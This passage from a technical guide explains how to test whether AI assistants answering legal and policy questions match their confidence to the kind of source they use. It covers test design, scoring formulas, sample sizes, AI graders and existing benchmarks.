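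A rising reward doesn't prove that any of these counter-measures has worked. Shao and colleagues found that higher reward during training didn't necessarily lead to better benchmark results. A builder should have people grade answers about laws not used in training, and stop training if the reward keeps rising but the grades don't.

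## Testing whether confidence follows the source

An assistant can learn good habits in training and still fail to apply them to an unfamiliar law, so a builder needs a test. It should score confidence as well as answers and citations, because an assistant can answer correctly, cite the right source, and still sound as sure of a news story as of a statute.

A useful test separately measures whether an assistant answers correctly, cites a passage that supports the answer, names the kind of source, and changes its confidence when the source changes. In the table, four invented assistants say how soon a developer must report an incident under SB 53, once with the statute and once without it, and each fails one part of the test.

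| Assistant | What it does | Correct | Supported | Source named correctly | Confidence follows source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Without the statute, repeats the Assembly analysis ("15 days from the incident"), labels it an official explanation and lowers its confidence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Gives the right deadline but cites the section of SB 53 that contains the definitions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
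| C | Without the statute, relies on METR's footnote and lowers its confidence, but labels the footnote official text | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | Without the statute, cites CalMatters, labels it a news story, and states 95% confidence, as it did with the statute | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Assistant A accurately repeats the committee's mistake, but the tester should still mark the answer wrong. Otherwise, the results won't show how often claims from official explanations are true.

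### Recognising a source without acting on it

Assistant D's fault is common in real models. For *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 scenarios in which sources disagree. They asked 13 models which source had the better track record and, in a separate conversation, which account to accept. Then they swapped the track records and measured how much the models' choices changed. They also measured how much those choices depended on whether reports rested on independent evidence. The table gives results for six models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

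| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Effect of swapping track records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |

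All six models could identify the more reliable source, but reliability did not affect Qwen3.8-27B's choices. The disputes had no right answer, so a larger effect of reliability isn't always better, and the models made choices instead of stating their confidence. Still, a tester can't learn how a model uses sources by asking it to classify them.

Good calibration doesn't settle the matter either, as Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, proved. They showed the same question with different evidence and split the error in a model's confidence into two parts. For a question with two versions, the split is:

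Error = (average confidence − average success)² + ¼ × (change in confidence − change in success)²

Suppose an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time with the statute and 70 per cent without it, but always states 82.5 per cent. Like the model that stated 85 per cent throughout, it is calibrated overall, so the first part of its error is zero. The second part is ¼ × 0.25², or about 0.016, and the assistant can reduce it only by varying its confidence between the versions.

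In a study of hospital cases, Li and colleagues rescaled the confidence of Qwen3.8-27B to match its success rate, which improved its Brier score from 0.127 to 0.099. But the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success fell from 0.353 to 0.286. Training the model on many versions of each case raised the correlation to 0.447 and improved the Brier score to 0.080.

### Building the test set

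A good starting point is questions that specify a date, such as "Was the AI Diffusion Rule in the Code of Federal Regulations on 1 October 2026?" Existing legal tests seldom do this properly. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) examined 53 legal benchmarks and found that 44 cite statutes in their reference answers but none grades which version of the law a model used.

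One of their own questions comes from a 2014 case in which Thailand's Supreme Court refused a sister's claim to a dead woman's social security payment. A 2015 amendment added siblings to the list of heirs. A model that reads today's text gets the 2014 case wrong while citing the correct section number, so checking section numbers misses the error. Across 13 models, reading the current text lowered scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 where an amendment had changed the rule, but did not lower them where it had changed only the wording. A tester should pick amendments that change the answer.

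Next, the tester should save a dated copy of every document and limit the assistant's search to that collection. Otherwise, a page could change between two runs, and the tester could mistake the effect for a change in the assistant. A saved collection can't show how well the assistant searches the live web, so the tester should also run a smaller live test. In that test, the tester should save what the assistant opens and log the pages that fail to load, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did with unavailable sources for *CompareDR*, a benchmark for research reports.

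Then make four versions of each question. They match the conditions suggested earlier for training examples.

| Official text | Documents supplied | A good answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The Code as of 1 October 2026 | "Yes, it was in the Code." | High |
| Removed | Cassidy Levy Kent's note of May 2025 | "The firm reports that BIS had rescinded the rule. I did not find the Code." | Lower |
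| Outdated | The Code as of June 2025 | "It was there in June 2025. I could not check for later changes." | Lower |
| Contradicted | The Code as of 1 October 2026 and the firm's note | "Yes, although one law firm reported a rescission in 2025." | High |

The confidence figure must be about the law, so the tester should ask how likely it is that the rule was in the Code on that date. An assistant could be almost certain in every version that "the firm reports a rescission", so a figure for that claim would not show whether its confidence follows the source.

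The number of documents can also reveal the version. Li and colleagues avoided this in their reading test by showing three paragraphs whenever they supplied any evidence. They added related but unhelpful paragraphs to reach three and shuffled the order.

The share of commentary that is wrong in a test affects how well calibrated an assistant appears. If a tester adds false client notes until 30 per cent are wrong, but only 10 per cent of real notes on such questions are wrong, an assistant with a realistic view of client notes will look overconfident. It is better to use the notes that a real search returns and report any invented ones separately.

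Finally, the test needs cases where confidence should stay high. The contradicted version is one. In another, an official web page is replaced with the official PDF of the same text. In a third, the question is what the law firm told its clients, so removing the Code should make no difference. An assistant that doubts everything will lose marks on these cases, as it would on the matched controls in LaunderBench.

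Demir's test of legal citations shows why this is necessary. The decision model Jev was the most cautious system, choosing a wrong holding in 30.1 per cent of the items with no right option. But it also rejected the right holding in 26.2 per cent of the items that had one, while every generative model did so in fewer than 8 per cent. Demir combines the two errors into one cost:

Cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

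Here k is the number of unnecessary reviews that are as bad as one wrong citation. Nobody has measured k for legal research, so Demir tried 1, 5 and 10. A builder could choose k by asking the people who will use the assistant.

### The scores

Calibration comes first, with a separate error and Brier score for each source class. Two more scores cover flags:

Missed flag rate = claims that need a flag and lack one ÷ all claims that need one

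False flag rate = claims that have a flag and don't need one ÷ all claims that don't need one

The last score compares matched versions:

Confidence change = average of (confidence with official text − confidence without it)

The tester compares this with the change in accuracy over the same pairs. When nothing relevant changed, the score is the average absolute change in confidence, which should be near zero.

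Three hypothetical assistants show why all of these are needed. Each is right 95 per cent of the time with official text and 70 per cent of the time with commentary, so its confidence should be 25 points lower with commentary.

| | Follows the source | Ignores the source | Doubts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence with official text | 94% | 90% | 50% |
| Confidence with commentary | 71% | 90% | 50% |
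| Calibration gap, official text | 1 point | 5 points | 45 points |
| Calibration gap, commentary | 1 point | 20 points | 20 points |
| Missed flags | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| False flags | 3% | 3% | 100% |
| Confidence change | 23 points | 0 points | 0 points |

The two assistants have the same flag scores, even though only one adjusts its confidence to the source. The other has learned to write "CalMatters reports" without becoming less confident.

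Calibration by source class doesn't replace the matched pairs, which keep the topic fixed. In an ordinary set of questions, the claims that rest on commentary may also be about more obscure laws, so an assistant could be less confident because of the topic rather than the source.

Small changes in a model's confidence may come from the prompt's wording rather than the source. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rate the same fixed answers again, using differently worded prompts with the same meaning. The ratings moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. A tester should therefore use the same wording within each pair and repeat the test with a few other wordings.

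### How many claims are enough?

If a share p of n independent claims is right, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 40 commentary-only claims and 70 per cent accuracy, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 56 to 84 per cent. With 400 claims, the margin is about 4.5 points. An assistant that states 80 per cent confidence would look acceptable in the smaller test and overconfident in the larger one.

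Forty claims are also too few for the usual ten bins. With four claims in a bin, accuracy can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, so a bin with 90 per cent confidence will show a gap of at least 10 points however good the assistant is. Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy works better for a small class.

The margin of error assumes that the claims are independent, but claims in one report usually aren't. If the assistant opens an outdated statute, it may get the deadline, the penalty and the definition wrong together. A common correction is:

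Effective number of claims = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of claims per report and r is the correlation between claims in the same report. With an assumed r of 0.2, 400 claims from 20 reports are equivalent to about 83 independent claims, so the margin grows from 4.5 to about 10 points. More reports with fewer claims in each would be a better use of the same marking time.

The versions of one question aren't independent either, so a tester who calculates margins by resampling should keep them together, as Wu and colleagues did with report pairs that answered the same query.

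Fairly few matched pairs are enough to measure a change in confidence. If the changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 pairs give the average to within about 4 points. The change in accuracy is harder to measure precisely because each answer is either right or wrong. If, across 100 pairs, removing the official text turns 28 right answers wrong and 3 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by 25 points, with a margin of error of about 10.

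### Can software do the marking?

Marking hundreds of claims by hand takes a long time, so a builder will want to use an AI grader. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs and 300 from AI-written case summaries. In half of the real excerpts, they planted errors such as invented cases, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. They then tested AI checkers on 390 of the 1,300 excerpts.

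GPT-5, working as an agent with legal search tools, found 84.4 per cent of the errors (its recall), but only 40.8 per cent of the passages it flagged contained a planted or known error (its precision). At those rates, it would raise about 120 false alarms for every 100 errors present. Its F1 score was 55.0 per cent. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 was more selective, with 62.8 per cent recall, 76.1 per cent precision and an F1 score of 68.8 per cent.

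False alarms would make up a larger share of the flags on a better assistant's work, because there would be fewer errors to find. About a quarter of the citations in the full set contain an error. The last column estimates the results if one in twenty did and each checker wrongly flagged the same share of correct citations as before.

| Checker | Errors found | Flags that were right in the test | Flags that would be right at 1 error in 20 |
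|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | about 10% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | about 34% |

These estimates are rough because the checkers flagged pieces of text rather than whole citations, and because a few of the "false" alarms were correct. The agent found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made before language models existed.

Missing documents caused some of the false alarms. The free database CourtListener had no match for 132 correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 per cent of them as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0 per cent. A grader for a policy assistant should therefore have the saved documents, with the relevant passage marked.

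Grading errors distort measured calibration. Suppose an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time and reports 95 per cent confidence. If the grader catches 84 per cent of its errors but rejects 6 per cent of its correct claims, measured accuracy is about 90 per cent, and the assistant looks 5 points overconfident. If the grader rejects more correct claims about statutes than about news stories, it could also hide a real difference in accuracy between the two. People should check a random sample of the grader's decisions in each source class, including claims it accepted.

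### What existing benchmarks score

*DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks taken from real requests to Perplexity's research agent. Experts wrote an average of 39.3 marking criteria per task, and 12 per cent of the criteria are about citing primary sources. The benchmark therefore rewards finding the right documents, but it doesn't score whether a report describes its sources accurately or makes its claims less confidently when primary sources are missing.

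*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepResearch-ReportEval, which scores a report's quality, its repetition, and whether each cited source supports its claim. A blog and a statute that support the same sentence receive the same score. Fan and colleagues suggest attaching confidence scores to the collected material as a future improvement.

CompareDR includes 40 tasks and 360 reports from nine systems. Of its 1,099 criteria, 144 are on evidence, which covers source quality, but none of its five scoring dimensions is about stated confidence.

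*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to scoring source class. It sorts each cited source into one of six types: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. It then combines those labels with a marker for state-controlled media to produce a score out of 100. It assigns the type to the source, not the claim, so a government page could earn full marks even when it is a poor source for the sentence that cites it.

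| Benchmark | Scores the kind of source? | Scores confidence? | Evidence on its AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO | Partly, through citations to primary documents | No | Three judges gave the same system 50.4, 70.5 and 75.5 |
| DeepResearch-ReportEval | No | No | 61.11% agreement with experts' rankings |
| CompareDR | Partly, within "evidence" | No | Matched human preferences for 86.25% of report pairs overall, but 58.75% on evidence |
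| NewsBench | Yes, six types | No | F1 of 0.75 on source type, averaged over the six types |

All three DRACO judges put the top four systems in the same order, so their scores are useful for choosing between products. Testing calibration also requires accurate absolute scores, because the tester compares a stated confidence of 80 per cent with the share of those claims that are right. A judge that marks every system 20 points too low can still rank them correctly, but it would make them all look badly overconfident.

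The CompareDR result is also discouraging for source testing, because the judge agreed with people least often on evidence. But there were only 80 pairs, each judged by one person, so the 58.75 per cent figure is uncertain.

### Remembered law

A model may know a statute from training and answer correctly after the tester has removed the text. The simplest check is to ask every question once without any documents. *GPBam* (2026) tests this more directly for German law by giving the model only the name of a law and an article number and asking it to reproduce the text.

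Demir hid the case names and citations in the legal passages and tested the models again. The models knew much of the case law but didn't depend on it to choose a holding. Invented statutes would help here as they do in training, but questions about them should have the same structure as questions about real statutes. According to *MemoReason* (2026), some earlier tests compared invented documents with an unrelated set of real ones, so a gap in scores could come from differences in question difficulty instead of memory.

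The right level of confidence also depends on how well the model remembers the law. If a model recalls SB 53 well enough to be right 93 per cent of the time without the statute, its confidence should hardly fall when the statute is removed. Li and colleagues allow for this by comparing each model's confidence with its own success rate. The assistant still needs to flag a claim it makes from memory, because the reader can't check that memory.

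Testing on new laws avoids the problem for a while. A model that finished training before July 2026 can't have the amendment to the EU AI Act in its training data, but later models may. A tester should report results on recent laws separately and keep adding newer laws to the test.

### When experts disagree

Human marking is less reliable than it sounds. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports on their own subjects. The researchers had hidden some claims with known answers among them, and most of these hidden claims contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly.

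The specialists did much better as auditors. Whenever an AI checker disagreed with an existing label, it had to supply evidence, and a specialist decided whether the checker or the label had the stronger case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9 per cent. A tester can copy this by storing a reason and a passage with every label and giving each corrected answer key a version number.

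This kind of audit misses labels that the AI checker gets wrong in the same way, because they never come up for review. The checker could also persuade a tired specialist to change a correct label. Auditing a random sample of undisputed claims would help with the first problem, and including hidden claims with known answers would reveal the second.

Written guidelines help too. When Wilde and colleagues refined their rules for sorting sources, agreement between experts rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their rule for checking facts suits law less well, because markers label a claim "true" unless the evidence clearly contradicts it, even when the point is ambiguous. An assistant that presented a disputed reading of a statute as settled would therefore get full credit.

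If two lawyers read the same current text and disagree about what it means, the claim should be labeled "unsettled". The tester should leave it out of the calibration figures and record whether the assistant told the reader that the point was open.
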